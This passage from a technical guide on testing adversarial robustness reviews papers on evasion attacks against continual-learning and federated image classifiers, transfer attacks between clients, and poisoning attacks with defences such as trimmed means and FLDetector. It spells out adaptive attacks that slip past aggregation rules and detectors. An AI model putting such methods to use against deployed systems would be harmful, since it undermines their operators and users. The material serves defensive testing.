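Kim and Lee's attacker counts any wrong answer as a success and takes no special steps to prepare for updates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, study a harder goal. Their attacker has only the first version of the model, trained on ten classes, and wants every later version to assign images to one chosen class among those ten. The attacker computes a single perturbation and adds it to every image. Liu, Liu and colleagues leave out untargeted attacks because, they argue, a large enough perturbation misleads continual learners anyway.

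Their measure is the average success rate over all $M$ versions of the model and all $C$ test images:

$$\text{SASR} = \frac{1}{MC}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x_j+\delta) = y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

Ordinary gradient attacks did poorly by this measure. MIFGSM, a standard one, averaged 21.64% across nine continual-learning methods on CIFAR-100 with ten stages. Liu and colleagues argue that such an attack relies on details of the first model that later training changes. Their attack, SAE, also uses CLIP, a public model that represents pictures and captions in the same space. SAE looks for a perturbation that fools the first model and also moves images towards CLIP's representation of the target class's name and away from the other classes. It leaves out training images that resemble the target class and randomly rotates, scales and shifts the rest, so that the perturbation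 doesn't depend on a few particular pictures.

SAE averaged 50.07% on CIFAR-100 and 29.71% on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs. These averages include the first version, which the attacker has. Without it, the average over the two datasets falls from 39.9% to 35.45%. The lower figure is the better estimate of how well the attack works after updates.

Results also depended heavily on the target. Across five continual-learning methods on CIFAR-100, the average was 87.20% for "bicycle" and 77.37% for "skyscraper", but 25.92% for "shrew" and 18.22% for "cloud". Liu and colleagues write that the average exceeded 50% for every target, but five of the ten averages in their table are below that. Several of their further experiments use "skyscraper", the second easiest target, so those results probably overstate what an attacker could achieve with an arbitrary class.

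The perturbation budget was 32/255, four times Kim and Lee's. With "skyscraper" as the target, halving the budget to 16/255 reduced the average from 77.37% to 54.15%. Adversarial training reduced the rate from 70.97% to 41.26% for iCaRL and from 62.35% to 51.26% for another method, Foster. Both methods lost about 13 points of clean accuracy.

A low success rate in this test can be another side effect of forgetting, because a model that has forgotten the target class will seldom predict it, with or without an attack. On CIFAR-100, a learner with no protection against forgetting had an average clean accuracy of 26.23%, and SAE succeeded against it only 9.38% of the time. The tester should check that each version still classifies ordinary images of the target class correctly before treating a low success rate as evidence of resistance.

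This average, like the marketplace's monthly averages in the section on threat models, doesn't show how long each altered image keeps working. SAE also uses the names of future classes, which Liu and colleagues' attacker knows but the marketplace seller doesn't. A test for the marketplace would have to run SAE with only the class names available when the seller uploads the photograph.

### New attack types instead of new classes

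A model can also need updates because attackers change their methods. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani et al., 2025) starts with a model that can withstand one type of attack and introduces others in sequence. The classes stay the same throughout, and all the training images remain available.

They describe what an operator might require of such a model. After someone discovers a new attack, the operator has a grace period to update the model. During that period, the model may perform worse, but only up to a stated limit. Afterwards, it must meet a stricter limit against every known attack. Union accuracy measures this combined performance as the share of images the model classifies correctly under every attack.

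In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the first attack limits the Euclidean size of the change to the image. The second, StAdv, slightly warps it. The third limits the change to each pixel, and the fourth, ReColor, shifts the colours. The table shows accuracy in percent when the designers trained the model on the first attack and then briefly on each new attack alone.

| Latest attack used in training | Clean | Euclidean | Warping | Per-pixel | Colour | All four |
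|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 91.17 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 1.24 |
| Warping | 80.89 | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 5.87 |
| Per-pixel | 87.99 | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 7.74 |
| Colour | 90.41 | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 |

With attacks in place of tasks, the usual formulas give a final average of 42.3 and forgetting of 22.2. Almost all the serious damage was to accuracy under the warping attack, which rose to 54.50% after training against warping. The next two updates reduced it to 3.93%, while clean accuracy rose by nearly ten points. An operator who checked only clean accuracy and the newest attack would have concluded that the model was improving, although an attacker who could choose among all four methods could make the model misclassify all but 2.49% of the images.

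Dai and colleagues' remedy is a penalty on how far an attack moves the model's logits. It follows from a bound on the difference between the model's average losses under two attacks:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \le \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(R_1(x_i) + R_2(x_i)\big) + D$$

Here $R_1(x)$ and $R_2(x)$ are the greatest Euclidean distances that the two attacks can move the logits of an image $x$. $M$ is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the logits, and $D$ accounts for sampling error. If neither attack can move the logits far, the model can't do much worse under one than under the other.

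Adding the penalty throughout raised the final union accuracy from 2.49% to 19.20%. Continuing to train on the old attacks as well as the new one helped more, raising accuracy to 29.44% without the penalty and 34.92% with it. Old attacks thus serve much the same purpose here as stored examples do in ordinary replay. Training a new model from scratch against the strongest of the four attacks on each image gave 37.44%, but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also outperformed updating on the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

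These falls in robustness have a different cause from those in Mi and colleagues' experiments. Dai and colleagues' model loses robustness because it is trained against a different attack. It always has access to its old images and the number of classes stays fixed, so missing data and a harder classification problem can't explain the losses. The test images also stay the same, so the rows are directly comparable as long as the set of attacks is fixed too. Union accuracy over only the attacks known at each stage would start at 69.70% and could fall simply because more attacks were included.

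The marketplace's classifier could face both kinds of change, with new classes every month and occasional new types of attack. Its testers would need a result for every combination of stage, task and attack. Five tasks give 15 combinations of stage and task, so four attacks would produce 15 × 4 = 60 robust accuracies, plus a union accuracy for each of the 15 combinations.

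## Testing a federated model, overall and for each client

A shared model can be much easier to fool on some clients' data than on others'. A hospital that treats mostly children gives it different images from one that treats mostly adults, and the model may have learned one kind far better. An evasion test of a federated model therefore needs a result for each client as well as an overall one. Clients that corrupt the training require different tests.

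### Setting up the test

The tester should attack the model that the victim uses. This is the global model from the released round in ordinary federated averaging, and each client's own version in personalised federated learning. A local model, which one client trains alone on its own data, is a useful comparison because it shows what that client would have had without joining the federation.

The procedure has five steps:

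1. Divide the training and test data among the clients in the same proportions, and save the division.
2. Train the system and save the model that each client would use.
3. Run a white-box attack on each client's model with that client's test images.
4. If the clients' models differ, try images made on each one against all the others.
5. Record the clean and attacked prediction for every image, along with its client and class.

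With 100 clients and 100 test images each, the third step takes 10,000 attacks, whether or not the clients share a model. The number of computations in the fourth step depends on whose images the attacker alters. If the attacker alters its own images, as a spammer alters its own messages, the tester can reuse the 10,000 altered images and only needs 990,000 new predictions. If the attacker alters the victim's images, the tester has to run separate attacks for each of the 9,900 ordered pairs of clients, or 990,000 attacks in all.

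Researchers usually create the clients by splitting a standard dataset. In an IID split, every client receives a random sample. In a shard split, each client receives a fixed number of classes. With 100 clients and five classes each, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form 500 shards of 100 images, and each client gets five shards. A Dirichlet split draws each client's share of every class $c$ at random:

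$$(p_{c,1}, \dots, p_{c,K}) \sim \text{Dir}(\beta)$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients and $\beta$ controls the skew. At $\beta = 10$ the shares are fairly equal, while at $\beta = 0.05$ a few clients get nearly all the images of a class and many get none. Two studies that describe their data as "non-IID" may have used very different splits, so the tester should report the splitting method, its parameter and the number of clients.

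### What an average hides

Suppose 90 clients each have a robust accuracy of 43% and 10 each have 13%. The average is (90 × 43 + 10 × 13) / 100 = 40%, which obscures the fact that an attacker can fool the model on 87% of the weak clients' images. Pooling the images can make the weak clients even harder to notice. If the strong clients have 200 test images each and the weak ones 20, the pooled robust accuracy is 42.7%.

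A standard deviation helps only a little. In this example it is 9 percentage points, but it would also be 9 if half the clients had 49% and half had 31%. The tester should publish every client's result, or at least the average for the weakest tenth.

Some clients will look weak by chance. If all 100 clients had a true robust accuracy of 40% and 100 test images each, the lowest measured result would typically be about 28%. One way to correct for this is to pick the ten weakest clients using half of each client's images and then measure their robust accuracy on the other half.

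For a shared model, results for each class offer another check. If clients differ only in how common each class is, client $k$'s robust accuracy is

$$A_k = \sum_c p_k(c)\, A(c)$$

where $p_k(c)$ is the share of its images in class $c$ and $A(c)$ is the model's robust accuracy on that class. If the model withstands the attack on 60% of cars and 15% of cats, a client with four cats for every car has a robust accuracy of 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 24%, while a client with the opposite mix has 51%. A server can estimate these figures from its own test set without seeing any client's images. The formula fails if the clients' cats also look different, and then only the clients' own data will do.

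### Early results on skewed data

Federated training by itself gives no protection against evasion. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) attacked undefended CIFAR-10 models with 40 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 0.031. Accuracy fell to zero for both a model trained on pooled data (from 94.26%) and a federated one (from 85.81%).

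They then had the clients train on PGD images made from their own data, while the server used federated averaging. The global model reached 57.99% clean accuracy and 31.95% robust accuracy with IID data, and 46.84% and 26.79% with non-IID data. Each robust figure is an average over four attacks, so it overstates accuracy against an attacker who could choose the best attack for each image. Three other federated training methods gave similar results.

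About 55% of the images that the model recognised withstood the attacks with IID data, and about 57% with non-IID data. In this comparison, the skewed data made the model recognise fewer images, but did not make the attacks more successful on those it recognised.

The same training method did much worse in the paper's AutoAttack experiment. Clean accuracy fell from 58.75% with IID data to 15.27% with non-IID data, and robust accuracy fell from 22.09% to 8.63%. A network that assigned every image to the same class would score 10% on both measures, so the model trained on non-IID data had learned very little. The main paper doesn't explain why clean accuracy on non-IID data was 46.84% in one experiment and 15.27% in another. A more skewed split or an unstable training run could be responsible, and testers can guard against both by repeating the experiment on several random splits.

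Zhang and colleagues' MNIST attack was also weaker than its budget of 0.3 allowed, because 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2 from its starting point. This may be why, on non-IID data, one defended model had 51.01% accuracy under the multi-step attack MIM but 46.49% under the one-step FGSM.

Their own defence, DBFAT, gives more weight to images near the decision boundary and keeps each client's outputs close to the global model's. On non-IID CIFAR-10, it reached 52.24% clean accuracy and 21.20% under AutoAttack. The weighting is harder to credit than the result. An image that PGD breaks in $d_i$ steps receives the weight

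$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}$$

In a batch of 50 images that need between one and ten steps, with an average of five, the weights range only from 0.960 to 0.996. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that removing the weighting lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.9. Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to have that effect, so either the program used a different formula or much of the change came from variation between training runs.

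### Why skewed data hurts

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a client with unbalanced data also generates unbalanced adversarial images. These are harder to fit than clean images, so the client's decision boundary becomes more biased than in ordinary training. Averaging the biased models then produces a poor global model.

The four-pixel classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose we add a constant $b$, initially zero, to its score, and one client has only cats while another has only dogs. An attack with a budget of 0.05 can lower a cat's score or raise a dog's score by 0.4. The client with cats can cancel the attack on all its images by raising $b$ by 0.4, because it has no dogs that this would make easier to misclassify. The client with dogs can do the same by lowering $b$ by 0.4. Both local models then look more robust on their own data, but the server's averaging returns $b$ to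 zero and removes the protection. A client with both animals couldn't protect them all by shifting $b$, so it would have to change the weights to reduce the attack's effect.

*RobQFL* (2025) reports a similar conflict in federated quantum machine learning. When each client held only a few labels, the overall robustness score on MNIST fell from 0.151 to 0.077. Adversarial training no longer helped, and the system in which no client used it did best. The paper attributes this to clients' gradients cancelling out when the server averages them. Results from small quantum models may not carry over to ordinary networks, but this explanation doesn't depend on quantum computing.

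One remedy is to give every client some images of every class. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) does this with a shared IID dataset for ten clients that otherwise have only one or two classes each. Each client generates adversarial images from both its own data and the shared data. The tester must keep the shared images out of the test set. A malicious client could also use the shared images to train a substitute model.

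### More recent defences

*When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* (Hossain, Fime and Imteaj, Findings of the computer-vision conference CVPR, 2026) proposes FAML, a method that combines adversarial training with meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly from little data. Each client also keeps its predictions on clean and adversarial images close to the global model's, except where a mask leaves out global predictions that seem unreliable. Without the mask, clients copied the global model's confident mistakes. Adding it raised accuracy under PGD from 35.15% to 43.20% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

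Adversarial training works best with large networks, which many phones don't have the memory to train. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the network into seven modules and trains them one after another, which reduces the memory requirement by 80%. In the paper's non-IID split of CIFAR-10, about 80% of each client's images came from two classes.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. The networks and splits differ between papers, so only rows from the same paper are directly comparable. Hossain and colleagues use $\beta = 10$ for their IID column and $\beta = 0.05$ for their non-IID column.

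| Paper | Training | Clean, IID | AutoAttack, IID | Clean, non-IID | AutoAttack, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | PGD adversarial training | 58.75 | 22.09 | 15.27 | 8.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues | DBFAT | 72.21 | 24.25 | 52.24 | 21.20 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 79.62 | 26.31 | 49.10 | 22.51 |
| Hossain and colleagues | CalFAT | 74.23 | 30.34 | 61.00 | 25.66 |
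| Hossain and colleagues | FAML | 77.78 | 32.49 | 62.25 | 26.52 |
| Tang and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | – | – | 79.74 | 55.01 |

In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, severe skew reduced the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training by 30.5 points, but its accuracy under AutoAttack by only 3.8. FAML's accuracy fell by 15.5 and 6.0 points, respectively. FAML trained on only 20% of the data, while the other methods used all of it.

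FAML's lead on skewed data depends heavily on the attack. Under PGD it scored 35.27%, 5.8 points higher than CalFAT, an earlier method designed for skewed labels, which scored 29.50%. Under AutoAttack the lead was 0.9 points. On SVHN the lead under AutoAttack was larger, 40.00% to 31.40%.

The PGD results need checking. With IID data, all eight methods had higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD than under one-step FGSM, which suggests that PGD wasn't working properly. BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, also reduced FAML's accuracy less than FGSM did in all six tests. At $\beta = 0.05$ on CIFAR-10, FAML's accuracy was 44.95% under BIM and 37.37% under FGSM. The AutoAttack figures are safer to use.

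Some of the methods that FAML beat had barely learned the task, and a defence should not get credit for outperforming them. On SVHN at $\beta = 0.05$, plain adversarial training reached 18.80% clean accuracy and 19.00% under PGD. The digit 1 makes up about a fifth of SVHN's test images, so a network that always answered "1" would score about the same with or without an attack, since no attack could change its answer.

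Results also depend on the number of clients. When Hossain and colleagues increased it from 10 to 50 on FMNIST, a set of small clothing images, CalFAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 43.80% to 27.52%, while FAML's fell only from 62.35% to 61.25%. They report accuracy by class but not by client.

### An unusually high robust accuracy

Tang and colleagues' 55.01% is more than twice any other non-IID result in the table and 11 points above the 44.04% that Croce and Hein measured for standard adversarial training on pooled data. Network size doesn't seem to explain the high result. With a much smaller network, Tang and colleagues obtained 66.57% clean accuracy and 54.33% under PGD, so about 82% of the images classified correctly without the attack were still classified correctly under it. The equivalent figure for a larger network in Mi and colleagues' joint training was 64%.

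As with Kim and Lee's Split MNIST results, one possible cause is the pixel scale. The standard deviation of CIFAR-10 pixels is about 0.25, so if the attack added 8/255 after the program had divided the pixel values by this number, it changed the original pixels by only about 2/255. A tester could check this by running the same attack code on a public model whose accuracy under AutoAttack is known.

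Comparisons within the paper are less affected, provided it used the same attack on every method. FedProphet reached 77.79% clean accuracy and 59.22% under PGD, compared with 79.74% and 56.76% when every client trained the whole network. FedRBN, which lets clients without enough memory skip adversarial training and borrow robustness from the others, reached 84.81% clean accuracy but only 42.88% under PGD. On Caltech-256, which has larger images and 256 classes, FedRBN had by far the highest clean accuracy, 78.38%, but 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

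Hossain and colleagues are more optimistic about letting clients skip adversarial training. They found that FAML was about as robust on SVHN and FMNIST when one client trained adversarially as when all of them did. But they measured this with PGD, so an operator should confirm the result with AutoAttack before relying on it.

### Attacks from one client on another

Kim and colleagues measured how accurate clients' models remain when another client uses its own model to attack them. They divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 40 clients and had every client attack every other with ten steps of PGD. For comparison, an outsider attacked the clients using a substitute model it had trained separately. FedEM, the personalised method they used, trains several shared models and gives each client its own mixture of them. pFedDef adds adversarial training to FedEM. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

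| Training | Clean | Attack by another client | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93 | 0 | 2 |
| Each client alone | 38 | 33 | 38 |
| FedEM | 76 | 13 | 21 |
| Federated averaging, adversarial | 80 | 30 | 77 |
| Each client alone, adversarial | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| pFedDef | 66 | 48 | 62 |

The fourth row shows how misleading an outsider test can be. Federated adversarial training was an almost complete defence against the outsider's attack, but accuracy was only 30% under an attack from a participant, who has the victim's exact weights. On a dataset of fake news articles, the outsider's attack had no effect on the 61% clean accuracy, while a participant's attack reduced it to zero.

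Personalisation raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 48% but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. It also widened the differences between clients, with a standard deviation of 12 points for pFedDef and 5 for the shared model. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the average was 35% and the standard deviation was 21 points, so some clients probably had very little protection. Kim and colleagues don't list individual clients' results in these comparisons.

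Their clean and attacked figures also come from different images. They measured clean accuracy on the victim's images and attacked accuracy on altered copies of the attacker's images. This suits a spam filter, but a model fitted to one client may already misclassify another client's unaltered images. The missing measurement is each victim's accuracy on the attacker's unaltered images. If it were 55% for pFedDef, for example, the attack would have lowered accuracy by 7 points rather than the 18 calculated from the table. For the shared model, average clean accuracy is the same on victims' and attackers' images when all clients attack one another and have equally large test sets.

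The 48% for pFedDef was measured against attackers who had a similar model, not the victim's own, so it doesn't replace a white-box attack on each client's model. The attack budget also prevents a direct comparison with most other studies. It was a Euclidean length of 4.5, whereas changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of only 1.74, if pixels run from 0 to 1.

Personalisation can be as simple as letting each client continue training on its own data after the last round. Kim and colleagues found that this extra training steadily increased resistance to attacks from other clients as the clients' models became less alike, but too much of it caused overfitting and lowered accuracy on clean data. With enough extra training, the adversarially trained shared model became about as resistant as pFedDef.

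They also tested up to three colluding clients, which averaged their perturbations. Averaging helped the attackers against FedEM but not against pFedDef. It is a weak way to collude, because if one client would brighten a pixel by 0.05 and another would darken it by 0.05, the average leaves it unchanged. A stronger test would add up the losses of all the attackers' models at each PGD step and search for one perturbation that fools them all.

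### A participant who can't read the weights

An app might hide the global model from the people whose phones train it. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2024) studies this case. The attacker controls a few clients that behave honestly throughout training, then pools their data to train a substitute model and uses that model to attack the federated one.

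In the main experiment, 100 clients had equal random shares of CIFAR-10. An attacker with the data of just one or two clients succeeded about 3% of the time. Starting from a network trained on other photographs and adding altered copies of the clients' images raised this to 36% with one client and 48% with two. With AutoAttack, the success rate passed 80% with three clients. Attacks succeeded more often in small federations. With ten clients in total, one malicious client succeeded over 60% of the time, and two reached 90%.

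These are transfer rates, which count only images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that the substitute misclassifies after it. Suppose the federated model classifies 900 clean images correctly, but only 600 of them meet the other two conditions. If it misclassifies 480 of those 600 after the attack, the transfer rate is 80%. If it still classifies the other 300 correctly, the attack has succeeded on only 53% of the 900. A substitute trained on little data may misclassify many clean images, which the transfer rate then excludes, so the tester should also report the federated model's accuracy on all the altered images.

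Attacks transferred less often when the clients' data were more skewed, when the data were spread over more clients, and when the server averaged more clients in each round. An attacker can recover some of this loss by keeping its clients' data separate and training the substitute with federated learning too. When the attacker had all the clients' data, this raised the transfer rate to 99%.

Li, Gao and Wang also conclude that federated models withstand white-box attacks better than centrally trained ones of similar clean accuracy. They stopped training each model once it reached a set clean accuracy. At about 80%, the adversarially trained federated model had a robust accuracy of 36.44% and the central one 23.27%. But the central model was still improving, and once fully trained it was better on both measures. It reached 89.46% clean and 46.09% robust accuracy, compared with 81.05% and 39.11%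 for the federated model. The comparison of fully trained models is more relevant to an organisation that could use either method, because those are the models it would be choosing between.

Some earlier work tested only attacks that don't use the victim's weights. In *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) left out white-box attacks because they thought attackers wouldn't normally know the model's parameters. They trained on four digit datasets and used a fifth for the attacker. Their baseline's accuracy ranged from 27.15% when the attacker used SVHN to 90.05% when it used MNIST. Part of the gap may reflect how hard SVHN is to read, but it still shows why testing with one arbitrarily chosen attacker isn't enough.

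### Transfer attacks without a white-box check

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example of the same problem. The clients use FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises local models for moving far from the global one. The attacker generates adversarial images on its own local model, using four attacks with 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, and tries them on other clients. Every undefended model fell below 1% accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with IID and non-IID data, including a CIFAR-10 model that had started at 94.49%.

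They also explain when such attacks should transfer. Two clients start each round from the same global weights, so their models differ only through local training. After $m$ local steps, the distance between the attacker's weights $w_A$ and the victim's $w_V$ satisfies a bound of the form

$$\|w_A - w_V\| \le \eta D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^l G_l, \qquad D = \sum_c |p_V(c) - p_A(c)|$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $G_l$ limits the size of the gradients and $b$ is a constant that depends on the training settings. $D$ compares the two clients' classes. If the attacker has equal numbers of cats and dogs and the victim has 90% cats, $D$ is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The published formula takes the absolute value after adding up the differences, which always gives zero because each client's shares add up to 1, but the experiments use the version above.

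A small $D$ therefore keeps the models similar, so an image that raises the attacker's loss should raise the victim's too. A large $D$ allows the models to differ but doesn't guarantee it. In the experiments, $D$ correlated moderately with the difference in loss, above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. Clients whose data resemble the attacker's should thus be in the most danger, but the accuracy tables can't confirm this because they give only averages. The tables also can't show whether skewed data helps undefended models, since all of those models fell below 1% accuracy.

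Xiong and colleagues' defence combines adversarial training with an input filter, which splits each image into components and learns how much of each to let through. For one CIFAR-10 model trained on IID data, the lowest accuracy across the four attacks was 78.01% with adversarial training alone and 79.87% with the full defence. With non-IID data, it rose from 45.14% to 49.89%.

Xiong and colleagues report no white-box attack on the victims' models and no adaptive attack on the filter, so these figures cover only participants who attack with their own local model and do not try to evade the filter. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a shared model's accuracy was 77% under a transfer attack but only 30% when the attacker had its weights, and the drop could be just as large here. Some of Xiong and colleagues' attacks also seem to have transferred badly. Their centrally trained model, which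 they present as an upper bound, lost at most 2.3 points from its 95.68% clean accuracy under any of the four attacks, far less than adversarially trained models normally lose to a direct attack at this budget.

A stronger test would start from what a participant already has, including the global weights from its latest round and a working copy of the filter. The tester should run PGD and AutoAttack on each victim's complete model, including the filter. The filter's gradients may be unstable when two components are almost equally strong. In that case, the attacker can leave the filter out of the gradient calculation, as with the rounding defence described earlier. The tester should then repeat the attacks with the attacker's filter settings instead of the victim's, and list the results and the value of $D$ for every pair of clients.

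## Testing federated training against malicious clients

A malicious client changes the model itself during training, so an adversarial test set can't show what the client did. If a model scores 70%, the tester can't tell whether it would have scored 85% without the attack. The tester therefore has to rerun the training with simulated attackers among the clients and compare the result with a run in which every client is honest.

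Testing a defence takes at least four runs:

| Aggregation rule | Attackers | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | None | Normal accuracy |
| Plain mean | Present | Whether the attack works |
| Defence | None | What the defence costs |
| Defence | Present | How much damage gets through |

Suppose a model trained without the defence reaches 85% accuracy when there is no attack and 83% under attack, while a model trained with the defence reaches 80% and 79%. The attack lowers accuracy by one point with the defence and by only two points without it, so it is too weak to test the defence. The defence itself lowers accuracy by five points when there is no attack.

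In the runs without attackers, the same clients should take part and train honestly. Accuracy varies by chance between runs, so the tester should repeat each run with several random seeds. With three seeds, testing one defence against one attack takes 12 complete training runs.

### Six choices and six common mistakes

The tester has to choose a dataset, a way to split it among clients, a training algorithm, the numbers of clients and attackers, an attack, and a measure of success. Raj P V and colleagues note that studies of robust federated learning still differ in most of these choices, so their results are hard to compare. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning and identified a common mistake in each choice.

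| Choice | Common mistake | How common | Khan and colleagues' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Using only MNIST, which is too easy | About 30% of papers | Use tasks of varying difficulty, including text |
| Data split | Giving clients IID data | About 50% | Use real clients' data or a skewed split |
| Training algorithm | Using FedSGD, which learns slowly | About 40% | Use a faster algorithm, such as federated averaging |
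| Clients and attackers | Testing only small federations | Only 24% test the cross-device setting | Test at a much larger scale too |
| Attack | Using only simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels | About 40% | Use strong published attacks and adaptive ones |
| Measure | Reporting only the global model's overall accuracy | Only 4% report results per client | Report each client and each class |

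The 30% figure for MNIST is doubtful. Of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues list, about 35 used MNIST, but only about six used it alone. MNIST accounts for a little over a quarter of the dataset uses in the list, which may be where the 30% came from.

The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. For an untargeted attack, it is the drop in accuracy from a run without attackers. For a backdoor, it is the attack success rate on inputs with the trigger, together with accuracy on clean inputs. The success rate also needs a baseline from a model trained without attackers. If that model already assigns 8% of 1,000 triggered images to the attacker's class, a rate of 9% after the attack is hardly evidence of a backdoor.

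### How a trimmed mean works

The trimmed mean is one of the simplest robust aggregation rules, and many newer defences build on it. For each weight in the network, the server sorts the values the clients sent, discards the $m$ largest and the $m$ smallest, and averages the rest. The server sets $m$ to the number of attackers it expects.

Suppose two of ten clients are malicious, and the eight honest updates to one weight are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8. The honest average is 0.45. The table shows what the server computes for different malicious updates.

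| The attackers' two values | Plain mean | Trimmed mean, $m$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 and 10 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| −10 and −10 | −1.64 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

When both attackers send −10, the server discards both values, but it also discards the two largest values, 0.7 and 0.8, which came from honest clients. The average therefore falls to 0.35. The attackers can get the same average by both sending 0.1, a value that an honest client also sent.

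Random noise is a weak test of a trimmed mean because it is as likely to fall above the honest values as below them, so its effects mostly cancel across the network's many weights and over many rounds. Attackers who flip labels train normally on mislabelled data, without accounting for which values the server will discard. An attack designed against the trimmed mean estimates which way the honest clients would move each weight, then pushes every weight the other way in every round.

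Khan and colleagues used two attacks of this kind. Stat-Opt pushes against the sign of the average honest update. Dyn-Opt uses a direction suited to the dataset and searches in every round for the largest change that still gets past the aggregation rule.

The damage also depends on how much the honest clients' updates differ. If their eight updates ran from 0.415 to 0.485 in steps of 0.01, the average would still be 0.45, but the two attackers could lower it only to 0.44. If the updates ran from −0.3 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, the attackers could change the average from 0.05 to −0.05, so the weight would move in the wrong direction. Non-IID data spreads out the honest updates, which lets attackers shift the average further.

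### Retesting the trimmed mean

Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean with 20% of clients malicious. With federated averaging, the Stat-Opt attack lowered accuracy by at most about two points on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR-10. Testing only on MNIST would have made the trimmed mean look like an almost complete defence.

They then varied how FashionMNIST, the clothing images called FMNIST in the previous section, was split among clients. One method puts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class, so clients in the same group have similar data. The other, the Dirichlet split, gives every client different data. All figures are percentages.

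| Split | No attack | Stat-Opt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, least skewed | 89 | 84 | 5 |
| Groups, most skewed | 84 | 75 | 9 |
| Dirichlet, least skewed | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Dirichlet, most skewed | 86 | 59 | 27 |

Making the Dirichlet split more skewed lowered accuracy without an attack by only two points, but more than tripled the accuracy loss from the attack. On skewed data, changing only the splitting method could increase that loss from 9 points to 27. On the most skewed Dirichlet split, Dyn-Opt reduced accuracy to 51%, eight points lower than Stat-Opt did.

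The training algorithm affects how long attackers have to do damage. In FedSGD, each client computes a single gradient per round, so training needs many rounds. An earlier study trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and Stat-Opt lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. With federated averaging, Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered it only to 96%. Unlike an easy dataset, a slow algorithm exaggerates the danger and can make a defence seem more necessary than it is. The safest choice for a test is the algorithm the operator will use.

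Overall accuracy can hide damage to particular clients and classes. On FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters grouped by writer, Stat-Opt lowered the trimmed mean's global accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most individual clients ended up below 66%. In another test, Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 examples from every class except one, leaving that class with just over half the data. Under attack, overall accuracy fell from 68% to 48% on this unbalanced dataset and from 70.82% to 42.66% on the balanced one. The fall was smaller on the unbalanced data only because the large class held up fairly well, dropping from 86.2% to 64.3%. When every class counted equally, accuracy on the unbalanced data fell from 52% to 27%.

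### Detecting attackers and repairing the model

Some defences try to identify and remove malicious clients. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its previous one and the latest change in the global model. It gives a high suspicion score to clients whose updates keep differing from the prediction, removes the group with the higher scores, and restarts training.

With slightly noisy images or labels, FLDetector found every attacker on MNIST and FashionMNIST without removing any honest clients, but it found no attackers on FEMNIST. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety among FEMNIST's clients, whose updates differ so much that a malicious one does not stand out.

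They also designed an adaptive attack. Each attacker computes the update that FLDetector will predict, then adds a harmful change about as large as the average prediction error, so the update differs from the prediction by a normal amount. The attack got at least some malicious clients past the detector in 30 of 32 tests. The table gives the results in percent when 20% of clients were malicious.

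| Dataset | Training | Attackers missed | Honest clients removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FedSGD | 100 | 45 |
| MNIST | Federated averaging | 100 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | FedSGD | 30 | 62 |
| FashionMNIST | Federated averaging | 100 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 | FedSGD | 33 | 35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Federated averaging | 67 | 17 |
| FEMNIST | Either | 100 | 0 |

In the first row, the detector is worse than having no detector. Out of 100 clients, it would remove 36 of the 80 honest ones and none of the 20 attackers, raising the malicious share from 20% to 31%.

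These results show which clients the detector removed, but not how much the remaining attackers reduced accuracy. An attacker who stays close to the predicted update may also do less harm. A complete test of a detector should report the final model's accuracy along with the detection rates.

FedRecover is a method for repairing a model after an attack. The server stores every client's updates during training. Once the attackers are identified, the server repeats the training without them, estimating most of the honest clients' new updates from the stored ones. The clients compute exact updates only in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and when an estimate looks abnormal.

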